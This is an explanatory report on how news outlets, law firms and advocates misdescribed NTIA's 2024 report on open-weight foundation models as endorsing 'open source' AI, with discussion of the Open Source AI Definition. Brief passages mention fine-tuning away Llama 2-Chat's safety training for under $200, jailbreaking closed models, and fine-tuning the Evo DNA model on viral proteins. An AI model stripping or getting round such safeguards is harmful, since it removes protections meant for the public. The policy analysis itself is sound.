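# How coverage of NTIA's 2024 AI report confused open weights with open source

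## What did NTIA's report examine and recommend?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report examines large AI models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. NTIA advised the federal government to monitor these models but not restrict them for now. Several news stories and at least one law firm described this as support for "open source" AI, a term that usually also concerns licence terms, code and information about training data.

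### What a developer can release

A model is made up of several parts, though people often talk about releasing one as if it were a single object. The weights are a file, often very large, of numbers learned from the training data, which can be text, images or other material. The code includes the software that trains the model and the software that runs it. The documentation describes the other parts. A model card gives technical details, intended uses and test results, and a data sheet records how the developer put the training data together, even where the data stays private.

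The licence sets the legal terms on which others may use whichever parts of a model the developer has published. Some AI licences restrict what people may do with a model or how they may pass it on, though NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce.

A developer can publish any of these without the others. Someone with the weights and enough code to run them can use and adapt the model, but cannot inspect its training data or repeat the training.

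Open source software is software whose source code is available under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Open source AI is a disputed term for AI released with those same freedoms. Definitions differ mainly over how much of the training data the developer must release.

NTIA gave several reasons for treating the publication of a model's weights as a large step. Users can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), which takes far less money and skill than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, and researchers put the cost of removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B at less than $200. The developer can no longer track who is using the model or take it back, because anyone with a copy can share it. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital, for instance, doesn't have to send patient records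 to an outside company. None of these effects depends much on whether the training data is public.

### The mandate

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". In section 4.6, he told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models for which the model weights are widely available", and then report to the president on their benefits and risks, with policy recommendations. The passages of section 4.6 that NTIA quoted do not contain the words "open source".

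NTIA opened the consultation on February 26, 2024 with a request for comment in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's daily journal of official notices. Its staff wrote that "openness" and "wide availability" were terms "without clear definition or consensus", and described gradients from fully closed to fully open. They also listed training data and code separately from the weights, as components a developer might or might not make available.

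Several of the questions concerned that separation. In the first, NTIA asked how it should define "open" or "widely available", and whether it could base the definition on the number of recipients, such as 10,000 or 1 million. In others, it asked how the risks and benefits of open weights would change if the developer also published the training data or source code at the same time. In question 6a, it asked in which ways open source software policy was "analogous (or not) to the availability of model weights", and in a later part of the same question, it asked which licences were most prominent and what trade-offs each involved.

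Question 6a in the Federal Register notice is decent evidence that NTIA distinguished open weights from open source software, because the agency asked whether the two were analogous. But since the comparison was with software, it doesn't show whether NTIA had a separate idea of open source AI.

NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. Many commenters rejected a simple split between open and closed. Google, for example, wanted the terms placed on a "gradient of access". The legal question of which licence applies and the technical question of which files are public both came up repeatedly.

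The startup group Engine told NTIA that documentation, weights and licence restrictions each affect how useful a model is to a small company.

### What the report covered

NTIA took most of its definitions from the executive order, which defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, is usable in many contexts, and has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

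NTIA uses "open foundation model" as shorthand for a dual-use foundation model whose weights the public can obtain, by download or some other route. The definition has no minimum number of recipients and no requirements for the licence, the code or the training data. A model with published weights and a restrictive licence therefore qualifies, as does one whose developer has published everything.

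NTIA read the size requirement, "tens of billions" of parameters, as excluding models with fewer than 10 billion. It acknowledged this as a limitation, since many capable models with open weights are smaller. Its example was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and so fell outside the definition, even though it beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which the definition covered, on a number of benchmarks.

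Within this scope NTIA looked only at marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add beyond closed models and existing technology. To count, a risk or benefit had to meet three conditions:

1. It differs in size between dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and such models without them.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition.
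3. It comes from models whose weights developers have yet to release, over and above the models already in circulation.

The third condition is there because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on unreleased models. NTIA said the condition mattered most for policies that would restrict release. The agency also warned against reading the test as permission to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist.

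This test is demanding, as two examples show. NTIA judged that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet, though in an endnote it gave AlphaFold, Google's protein-structure system, as a counterpoint. It also thought the current open models in scope might add little risk of political deepfakes, because people could already make them with closed models.

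NTIA did find that open models added to the risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, compared with both closed models and older tools. But the models responsible were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that NTIA named, has 860 million parameters. So perhaps the clearest present harm in the report came from models outside its formal scope, and NTIA said that its section on societal effects extrapolated from such models.

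The first condition matters most to the confusion over terms because it sorts models only by whether their weights are available. It groups a model under a restrictive licence with one whose data and code are all public, so the results cannot show whether open source release is safer or riskier than publishing weights alone.

### Three options and a two-sided finding

NTIA weighed three approaches.

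The first option was to restrict the availability of weights. The government could ban wide distribution of some classes of model, impose export controls, require staged release, or review a model's licence before its developer published the weights. Supporters argued that this would keep dangerous capabilities, such as those of models trained on biological data, from hostile states and criminals. NTIA weighed this against the harm to research and outside scrutiny, the chance that talent and investment would move abroad, and the likelihood that other countries would publish comparable models anyway. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights. A rule based on model size would also miss small image generators.

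The second option was to monitor the models continuously and build the government's ability to respond. This gives the government more time and lets it intervene more narrowly later. It also costs public money, burdens companies (especially small ones) and may force them to disclose proprietary information.

The third option was to accept or promote openness, either by leaving the market alone or by backing open models through subsidies, procurement rules or favourable regulation. This would place the least regulatory burden on developers. NTIA objected that the government would be less able to understand the risks as they developed, and that incentives for openness might make some of them worse.

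NTIA chose the second option and kept the first in reserve. The government would collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Collecting evidence could include compulsory audits, even of closed models, because what the best closed models can do today is a fair guide to what open ones will do later. NTIA called this time lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. Among commenters, the Center for AI Policy estimated it at around a year and a half and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year, while Meta said that no general estimate was possible.

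An appendix gives an example of how a threshold might work. If a language model enabled someone with a specialised master's degree to build a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restriction, the responsible agency should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. NTIA presented this as an illustration, not a proposed rule, but it shows that restriction remained an option under the plan. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

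NTIA's central finding was that the evidence was not sufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to show that restrictions "will never be appropriate in the future". It stated both parts of this finding in the executive summary, the recommendations and the conclusion. Repeating only the first part misrepresents a finding of insufficient evidence as an endorsement.

Researchers mostly study models after their release. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after a dangerous model, open or closed, had been released. It still thought a ban would be worse at this stage, partly because a ban would cut off the research needed to settle the question.

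The report also offered some encouragement. Its executive summary, which NTIA also posted as a web page on July 30, 2024 (*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, 2024), described the recommendations as supporting developers who choose to make weights widely available "at this time". Elsewhere, NTIA suggested subsidies for open models. "Support" is therefore a defensible word for NTIA's position if the time limit is included, though it is harder to say what NTIA supported.

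### Did NTIA separate open weights from open source?

The claim that NTIA "explicitly separated" open weights from open source has considerable support, but as a correction to the coverage it is an overstatement.

NTIA's report implies that downloadable weights alone do not make a model open source. The best evidence is a short passage on the spectrum of openness. NTIA wrote there that it focused on widely available weights, but that developers can release models with "varying levels of openness". It said developers can make weights, code, training or fine-tuning data, and documentation available through different channels and under different restrictions, and it discussed licences separately. In its pages on competition, it called widely available weights "only one of many components" in the gradient of openness. An endnote defining limited access also lists weights, source code and training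 data separately.

NTIA never defined open source as it applies to AI. The glossary defines dual-use foundation models, open foundation models and model weights, but has no entry for open source. The Open Source Definition, the standard list of criteria for open source software licences, appears only in endnote 168, as the reference for a sentence about programmers who make their software freely available.

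NTIA's own usage is also loose. It addressed security advice to developers of AI models "whether open or closed source" and wrote of companies investing in "open source models". The clearest example is a scenario in which countries adopt conflicting rules and the internet fragments. NTIA first described this as states restricting "open-source systems" and, on the next page, as a state prohibiting "open model weights", treating the two terms as interchangeable. (In the discussion of weapons, however, "open source information" means material that anyone can find in public.) The shorthand "open foundation model" also blurs the distinction, since it applies the broad word "open" to a test that concerns only weights.

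NTIA distinguished open weights from open source through its choice of scope and its list of components. Neither the body of the report nor its 286 endnotes state outright that the two are different, so a journalist who read only for a definition would not have found one.

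## How did the press and advocates describe the report?

NTIA published its report of about 70 pages on July 30, 2024, along with a short press release and a fact sheet. Many outlets ran stories that day. Several stories took sentences almost word for word from the press release and fact sheet.

### What NTIA told reporters

NTIA (2024) titled its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". The release refers to "open models", "open model weights" and "open-weight" models, and never uses the phrase "open source". But its first sentence describes the recommendations as "embracing openness in artificial intelligence", without mentioning weights, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo repeated "embracing openness" in her statement. Many readers know "open" as a technical word mainly from open source software, so it isn't surprising that some reporters wrote "open source".

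In the fact sheet, NTIA (2024) announced recommendations "in support of making the key components of powerful AI models widely available". The plural "components" is misleading, since the report concerned one component, the weights. NTIA went on to call these "open-weight" models, which helps a careful reader, but anyone who stopped after the first sentence would think that NTIA backed the release of several parts of a model, which is much closer to open source.

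Neither document includes the report's central finding, that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Both include NTIA's advice not to restrict weights for now and mention possible restrictions later. A reporter who worked only from the publicity would have known about this advice but not that it rested on a lack of evidence.

### One Associated Press story in four versions

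The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency whose stories other outlets reprint, so the wording of its reporter, Matt O'Brien, reached readers of many publications. Fortune posted an early version of his story, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, at 5:35 a.m. Eastern time. In it, O'Brien (2024) wrote that the White House was "coming out in favor of 'open-source' artificial intelligence technology" and saw no need right now to restrict companies from making "key components" of their systems widely available. The fact sheet uses the same plural phrase, and O'Brien probably took it from there.

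The quotation marks around "open-source" suggest that the term is in doubt, but Fortune's version doesn't explain why. It lacks two paragraphs, included in the other three versions, that give the best short account of the problem in the news coverage. In the first, O'Brien traced the term to software whose code anyone can examine, modify and build upon. In the second, he explained that AI involves more than code, so computer scientists define open-source AI differently depending on which components are public and whether their use is restricted.

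PBS posted the story at 2:02 p.m. as *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024). It included both paragraphs and had quotation marks around "open-source" in the lead but not in the headline. The Long Island newspaper Newsday also carried both paragraphs and kept the quotation marks in the lead. *White House Backs Open-Source AI* (2024), on the Indian business site Rediff Money, included both paragraphs without the quotation marks around "open-source".

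AP probably added the two paragraphs after Fortune posted the story, though Fortune may have cut them. Fortune's text has "OpenAI who advocates" where the other three have "OpenAI advocating", and another verb in that sentence also differs. Fortune's version looks like an early draft that AP later tidied. Rediff's timestamp is 19:00, which is 9:30 a.m. in Washington if it is Indian time, so the explanation was probably circulating within four hours. People who read the story early that morning saw the quotation marks but not the explanation for them.

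The quotation marks missing from Rediff's copy were probably lost through a technical fault. Newsday's text mixes curly and straight marks, and Rediff's copy keeps the straight ones but lacks all the curly ones, even those around the words of Alan Davidson, who was the head of NTIA. It would therefore be unfair to treat the missing marks as an editor's decision to drop the warning. Rediff's own desk wrote the headline, though, so that can fairly be treated as an editorial decision.

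O'Brien quoted only half of the two-sided finding, that "current evidence is not sufficient" to warrant restrictions. The omission does little harm because he next reported the call for monitoring and for a government "prepared to act if heightened risks emerge". The phrase "in favor of" in his lead is a larger overstatement.

### From weights to source code

Other outlets used "open source" without quotation marks or an explanation. Axios wrote in *Biden admin embraces open source models* (2024) that the administration was "instructing the government" not to restrict such models. NTIA can only advise, and Axios called the advice a "policy recommendation" a few lines later. Axios also changed the meaning of an item from the fact sheet by shortening it. NTIA had listed "restricting access to material components", meaning the physical materials for a weapon, as a possible response to biological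 risks. Axios wrote only of "restricting access", which in a story about models reads as restricting access to the models.

The technology site ZDNet credited open-source AI with benefits that NTIA had attributed to open weights and open models. Its story, quoted at length in *A New White House Report Embraces Open-Source AI* on the discussion site Slashdot, introduced a list of nine items as the report's "key benefits of open-source AI models". None of the nine contains the words "open source". The first is NTIA's own sentence about "open-weight" models, barely altered, and the eighth concerns running open weights on local devices.

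Slashdot readers noticed the confusion. One asked whether anybody had bothered to specify what "open source" was. Another pointed out that by the classic definition an open source model would come with its full training data and training algorithms, and concluded that the story must mean only that people could run, retrain or extend the weights. That reader worked out NTIA's actual subject from the context, but the story should have made it clear.

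Some outlets explained the term "open source" by referring to code. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that NTIA "says it supports the development of open source artificial intelligence", and said that open source software lets anyone study or build upon its code. Shibu's *Revolutionary Tools*, in the business magazine Entrepreneur, described open-source models as ones that let everyone "see the code the AI is based on". It also reported a cybersecurity executive's view that keeping models open eases concerns about biased training data. Openness may ease those concerns if the developer publishes the data, but published weights alone don't let anyone inspect it.

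Nextgov, a federal technology news site, made the plainest factual error, though its headline, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, was one of the better ones. The article wrongly reported that NTIA had recommended that the administration "embrace open-source code". It then used "open-source weights" and "open source models" interchangeably, and reported a finding that weights "should be publicly available", although NTIA had left that decision to developers.

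Lawyers also equated open weights with open source. The Australian firm Gilbert + Tobin described NTIA's task as a review of models "whose weights are widely available (open source)", and then used "open source" for NTIA's subject through most of a long note. The firm otherwise informed its readers well. It warned that developers need more than weights, quoted both halves of the finding and correctly reported that NTIA chose monitoring. An attentive reader can tell what the firm meant by "open source" because the phrase appears right beside the words it explains, but a client who remembers only "open source" might well assume that NTIA had also examined licence terms.

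The shorthand was avoidable. *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the US law firm Akin, summarised the report on the day of its release and kept to "open model weights". McKay's headline for the AI news site Maginative, *NTIA Recommends Monitoring, But Not Restricting Open-Weight AI Models*, gave both the report's subject and its advice.

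MeriTalk, which covers government technology, was also exact in its terms, largely because it reused whole sentences from the press release. RFID Journal's *U.S. Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation* (2024) did much the same. The drawback was that both also repeated "embracing openness" without comment. Outlets that stayed close to NTIA's text kept its vocabulary, while several that put the news in their own words used the more familiar term "open source".

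### Did advocates call it support for open source?

Some did, but several of the groups that welcomed the report were more careful than the press.

Public Knowledge, a US group that campaigns on technology policy, called the report a careful assessment of "the open release of AI model weights" and referred to open models throughout. *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), from the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, used "open models" and "open-weight models" and noted that the evidence on marginal risks was still uncertain. MeriTalk quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used the term "open foundation models". The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, quoted NTIA's recommendation at length, including the words "at this time" and the call for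 monitoring. It used "open source" only for software and its own projects.

The most precise reaction came in September from Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke wrote that widely available weights are "only one form" of openness, and that developers might also release code, training data or details of a model's design and testing. Venzke added that experience with open source software does not make it easy to predict the effects of each step.

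Three other organisations did describe the report as recognition of open source AI. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, wrote in *NTIA Report Recognizes Role of Open-Source AI* (2024) that NTIA had recognised that "open-source AI models play an important role". Darío Gil, IBM's research director, told Nextgov that the company welcomed "the government's recognition of the benefits of open-source AI innovation". Jenn Taylor Hodges of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was happy to see the government "further recognize the importance of open source AI", according to MeriTalk.

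All three must have known that the report was about open weights. BSA called it a report on "open model weights", and Gil called it the "open weight AI models report" in the same sentence in which he praised open source. Two days later, Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024) described the subject as "open-weight" models and quoted both halves of the finding.

IBM and Mozilla may have used the looser term because it helped their requests. Gil wanted faster investment in open-source AI, and Hodges wanted more federal resources for it. A report that recognises open source supports those requests better than one that finds too little evidence to restrict weights. This is a guess about motive, and habit would explain the wording just as well, since Mozilla grew out of the open source movement.

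So of the advocates quoted here, only BSA, IBM and Mozilla can fairly be accused of confusing open weights with open source. Even they claimed less than the boldest headlines did. They credited NTIA with recognising the value of open source AI, but none said the agency had recommended open licences or the publication of code and data.

### What follows from advice not to restrict weights

Some of the "open source" headlines are still roughly true. Definitions of open source AI differ, but an open source model normally has public weights, because nobody could freely run or change it without them. NTIA's advice against restricting public weights therefore covers open source models as well as other models with downloadable weights, so "No need to restrict open-source AI, for now" follows from it.

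The German news site The Decoder used "open-source" for most of its article *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*. Nearly everything it reported about NTIA's advice is still correct if readers take the term to mean "open-weight".

NTIA studied only models with at least 10 billion parameters, so its formal advice doesn't cover smaller open source models, though the headline's "open-source AI" would include them. The advice also covers models with public weights and restrictive licences, which many people would not call open source. A company with such a model might read the headline and wrongly conclude that the news didn't concern it.

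It does not follow that NTIA "embraces open source". To do so, it would have had to favour something that distinguishes open source from downloadable weights, such as a free licence, published code or information about the training data. NTIA recommended no licence and did not ask developers to publish their code or data. Its closest recommendation was for audits, disclosures and transparency, compulsory if appropriate, which would also apply to closed models.

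If every developer kept its code and data private and published its weights under a licence that banned commercial use, no open source model would exist, but the government could still follow NTIA's advice fully.

The Axios headline attributes a preference to the administration that the report does not contain. NTIA's *Recommendations*, a web version of the report's recommendations chapter, does say that the government "should also support openness in ways that enhance its benefits", and suggests that fiscal policy could help open foundation models. Some of that help would reach open source developers, but developers with restrictive licences would get it on the same terms, so it would give nobody a reason to choose open source. Mozilla's blog post fairly described the effect of the advice on open source when it called NTIA's approach one that "supports the ability of open source AI to flourish".

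### "Not for now" is not an endorsement

Some coverage used the right term but misreported NTIA's advice. *Biden-Harris Administration Wants to Keep AI Models Open* (2024), from the telecommunications news site Broadband Breakfast, used NTIA's own term, "open foundation models", but reported a recommendation that large AI models should continue to be accessible to everyone. NTIA did not ask developers to open their models, and it kept the option of restricting some of them later. *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses ‘open’ AI models* (2024), from the AI news site DailyAI, likewise described "a policy endorsing open models", though it did mention the call for monitoring.

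This mistake is separate from the confusion over open source. Broadband Breakfast overstated the advice but described the models correctly, while The Decoder reported the advice well but used a looser name for the models. The Axios headline would still overstate the advice if "open source" were corrected to "open-weight", because "embraces" is too strong in either case.

NTIA had considered something like an endorsement, which its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* calls "accept or promote openness", but chose monitoring instead. In the full report, NTIA saw "several significant drawbacks" to the option it rejected.

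The claim furthest from the report is that NTIA found the benefits to be greater than the risks. Rediff Money put this in the summary above its copy of the AP story, though O'Brien had written nothing like it. Gilbert + Tobin credited NTIA with a "cautious yet optimistic view" that open source AI would do more good than harm. NTIA used the phrase "cautious yet optimistic" to describe the path it recommended, and the firm added the prediction.

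NTIA had declined to make that judgement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA report reveals support for open AI models* quotes NTIA's statement that models were changing too fast "to conclude whether open foundation models, overall, pose more marginal risks than benefits", or the reverse. A reader of Rediff's summary or the law firm's opening would think NTIA had settled the question.

NTIA is partly to blame for this second mistake. It headed its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models", so it is understandable that DailyAI reported an endorsement. NTIA is much less responsible for reporters' use of "open source", a term its press release and fact sheet never used, though the phrase "key components" probably added to the confusion.

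## What does open source require beyond downloadable weights?

"Open source" has had a settled meaning for software since 1998. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the Open Source Definition, which has ten criteria. Under these criteria, a licence cannot exclude any person, group or field of activity, so one that bans commercial use does not qualify. The program must also come with its source code, in the "preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program".

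A reporter in July 2024 could have applied most of these criteria to an AI licence fairly easily. The source code criterion is harder to apply because a model has no exact equivalent of source code.

### Why the software definition does not fit a model

A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file the computer runs. To change the program, programmers edit the source and compile it again, because the binary is nearly unreadable. Weights resemble a binary in that nobody writes them by hand and people can't tell from the numbers how they were produced. But people do modify weights directly. For example, a hospital can fine-tune a model's weights on its own notes, so that the model writes in its house style, without ever seeing the original training data.

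The preferred form for modifying a model depends on the change. Suppose a hospital finds that the model recommends a wrong dose. Fine-tuning may correct the answer, but it won't reveal which documents caused the error or what else the model learned from them. To find out, the hospital needs the training data or a very good description of it. To remove the documents and retrain the model, it also needs the training code.

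The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into the training data of OLMo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They could do this because Ai2 had released the full training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

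### What NTIA heard before it published

The Open Source Initiative (2024) wrote in its March 27, 2024 comment to NTIA that its definition of open source software "does not cover this new era of AI systems". It explained that in software, the code, the compiler and the binary are clearly separate. With AI, the idea of modifying the source code "becomes fuzzy", and it was an open question whether the training data, the weights or both should count as the source.

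The Open Source Initiative was already drafting a separate definition for AI, which it expected to announce in late October. NTIA's glossary has no entry for open source, possibly because the organisation best placed to supply one had told the agency that its definition wasn't ready.

The Initiative also asked federal policymakers to encourage open source AI "to the greatest extent possible". NTIA's advice on weights fell well short of that.

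The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, uses the narrower term "open-weights models". Its staff published a post on these models in July 2024, and NTIA quoted a line from it at endnote 178. On July 25, five days before NTIA's report came out, FTC chair Lina Khan said the agency uses this term because the software meaning of "open source" does not "translate neatly to AI" (Khan 2024, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*). She added that the licence still matters, since a developer could publish weights on terms that stop others from competing.

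According to Jung, in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*, FTC staff credited open-weight models that run on a consumer's own device with improving "privacy, security, and auditability". The staff were perhaps too generous about what weights allow, since an auditor still couldn't check the training data.

Reporters therefore had no agreed definition of open source AI on July 30, but two federal agencies were using a plain name for the models NTIA had studied.

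### The definition that came three months later

The Initiative was still revising its draft of the Open Source AI Definition on August 21, when Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) reported that the clause on training data was the most "hotly debated". *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) records that the Initiative announced version 1.0 on October 28, so it would be unfair to fault the July coverage for ignoring it.

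Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open source AI system gives everyone the same four freedoms as open source software. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide three things:

- The parameters, including the weights, on terms that the Initiative approves. The definition says "terms" because the law has yet to settle whether copyright covers weights at all.
- The complete source code for training and running the system, under an approved licence. This includes the code that processed and filtered the data.
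- "Data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the training data, including any that nobody may share, and explain how it was obtained, selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or for sale, and where to get it.

Open source terms can require anyone who modifies the system to release the new version under the same terms, as some software licences do, but they cannot restrict what people use the system for.

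The definition also covers the phrase "open source weights", which Nextgov had used to describe the subject of NTIA's report. Weights qualify only if the developer also supplies the code used to produce them and information about the training data. By this standard, downloadable weights alone are not open source, even under the most permissive licence.

News coverage of OSI's new definition was also imprecise. The Verge's headline *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) suggests that developers must publish the data itself, but the definition accepts a detailed description of data they cannot legally share.

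### The dispute over training data

Many open source advocates think a description of the training data is not enough. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argued that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a contributor to the Initiative's forum similarly argued that if every compiled copy of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, vanished, anyone could rebuild it from the source, whereas nobody outside Meta could rebuild the weights of its Llama models if they were lost.

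Training a model isn't quite like compiling software. The Open Source Initiative points out in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on making an identical copy, because without the data an outsider may be unable to build even a rough equivalent.

In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, the software-freedom campaigner Kühn (2024) objected that the definition doesn't ensure that the public can reproduce how a system was built. Kühn blamed the Initiative for wanting a definition that existing systems could meet, and thought it should have published "recommendations" instead. But Kühn was less certain about the right answer, and expected the best minds to need at least a decade to find it.

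The Initiative gave two reasons for accepting data information instead of the training data itself. One is that practitioners don't normally use the data to modify a trained model. Volunteers who analysed AI systems during the drafting judged the code for training and data processing more important for that purpose than access to the data. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* supports part of this view, on the grounds that a model has no human-written form that could serve as source code.

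The other reason the definition doesn't require all the training data is legal. Patients may let a developer train on their records but not publish them. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that EU copyright law lets developers train on some copyrighted material but not pass it on. Large datasets also tend to contain protected works by accident, and discovering one shouldn't end a model's open source status. The Initiative argued that requiring all the data would shrink open source AI to a tiny niche.

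The Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that is free to reshare. They must say where to find public data that they may not be able to pass on, and where to get data that others can buy. Only data that nobody may share, such as medical records, can stay private. Developers must still describe this data well enough for others to assemble a similar set, as another hospital might from its own patients.

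The legal reason is a good argument against forcing hospitals to publish records, but a weaker one for calling the resulting model open source, since outsiders still can't inspect the records. The practical reason holds for fine-tuning but not for the OLMo experiment, which needed the data itself. By 2025 the Initiative was praising OLMo as a project whose models were trained entirely on open datasets, so at least one project would have met a stricter definition.

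Debian, the volunteer project behind a free operating system, came close to voting on this question in 2025. Its guidelines for free software were the basis of the Open Source Definition. In Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), developer Mo Zhou proposed in April that models released without their original training data or program do not meet the guidelines, even under a free licence. If the proposal had passed, Debian would have kept such models out of its main archive. Zhou withdrew it in May, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared" to vote.

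The critics want more than the Initiative does, but their dispute hardly matters for judging the coverage of NTIA's report because both want more than downloadable weights.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The new definition did not settle how people use the term. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original software definition, told FOSS Force (2025) that most AI vendors had not accepted the Initiative's authority and that "openwashing", calling something open source when it isn't, was still a problem. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, said the organization avoids the term "open source AI" where it can. Brock would rather describe each component's openness separately.

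In August 2026, Mozilla president Mark Surman presented a framework in *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that treats openness as a gradient and assesses data, code, weights and documentation separately, much as NTIA had in its discussion of openness. The Open Source Initiative instead sets a minimum that every system must meet. The two approaches are compatible because the gradient describes what a developer has released, while the minimum determines whether the release qualifies as open source. The minimum is therefore the relevant test for a news story that calls a system "open source".

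The Open Source AI Definition may be revised. A conference session, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), was to include an update on recommendations to the Open Source Initiative's board for a new version. The Initiative then invited people from industry, academia and government to its first *Open Source AI Salon* (2026), on October 21, 2026, to examine the definition's impact. Version 1.0 was still current when the Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared on December 1.

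### Licence and completeness vary independently

A model can fall short of open source because its licence restricts its users or because its developer withheld components. The four models below show each combination of these two conditions. BLOOM comes from BigScience, an international research collaboration, and DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company.

| | Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | OLMo (Ai2, 2024) |
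|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Licence for the weights | Meta's own; bans listed uses, and companies with over 700 million monthly users at its release need Meta's permission | Responsible AI licence; bans listed uses | MIT; no limits on use | Apache 2.0; no limits on use |
| Training code | Not released | Released | Not released in full | Released |
| Training data | General description | Detailed description; part of the data released | General description | Released |
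| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Fails on licence and components | Would probably pass with a different licence | Fails on components | Passes |

Before the Open Source Initiative released its definition of open source AI, its volunteers tested it on real systems. OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2 failed, and Llama 3.1 has the same shortcomings. The Initiative stressed that these results were not certifications.

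DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. A company can build almost anything on the model without asking, but can't see what data DeepSeek used to train it. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, also without disclosing the training data.

A developer can also change the licence and little else. Brock told FOSS Force that DeepSeek's weights came under a custom licence with restrictions on use. That was true of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, but the company released R1 under the MIT licence a month later. DeepSeek kept the training data for both models private.

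Permissive licences are now common among the leading open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey had a licence that the Initiative approves, but warns that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. Anyone who checks only the licence will count too many models as open source.

NTIA's definition of open foundation models set a minimum of 10 billion parameters. Llama 3.1's larger versions could meet the definition despite their licence, but OLMo's largest version in July 2024 had only 7 billion parameters. None of the five systems that passed the Initiative's test had more than 12 billion. Most of the models with the best claim to be open source AI that summer were therefore too small to meet the report's definition, although headlines said the report had endorsed them.

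## When does the difference change a decision?

The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters little for preventing misuse, because nearly all the added danger comes from the weights. It matters more to people who want to audit a model or build a competing product, and under European law it can determine which duties a developer has.

### Misuse

If a criminal downloads a model to write phishing emails, it makes little difference to them whether the licence forbids fraud or whether the developer published the training data. They will ignore the licence, and they can run the model without the data.

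The criminal can also remove the model's safeguards. People get round the safeguards of closed models too, with cleverly worded requests or by fine-tuning through the developer's online service, but the developer can respond by screening what users send and adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data. NTIA found that these defences don't work reliably once the weights are public.

Leaving a dangerous ability out of the model doesn't solve the problem for long. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA about Evo, a DNA model with public weights. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses aren't known to cause disease, but the center used the example to show that a developer's decision to withhold an ability is "far from final".

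A licence may have some force over the largest models. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. A cloud company could cut off a customer who broke the licence, but only if someone noticed the breach. Publishing the training data could also add some risk if it contained material such as unpublished research on pathogens. These are exceptions, and an official who wants to know whether criminals can get a model mostly needs to know whether its weights are public.

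This is the best defence of using the two terms interchangeably. It probably also explains why the executive order's questions were about weights and not licences.

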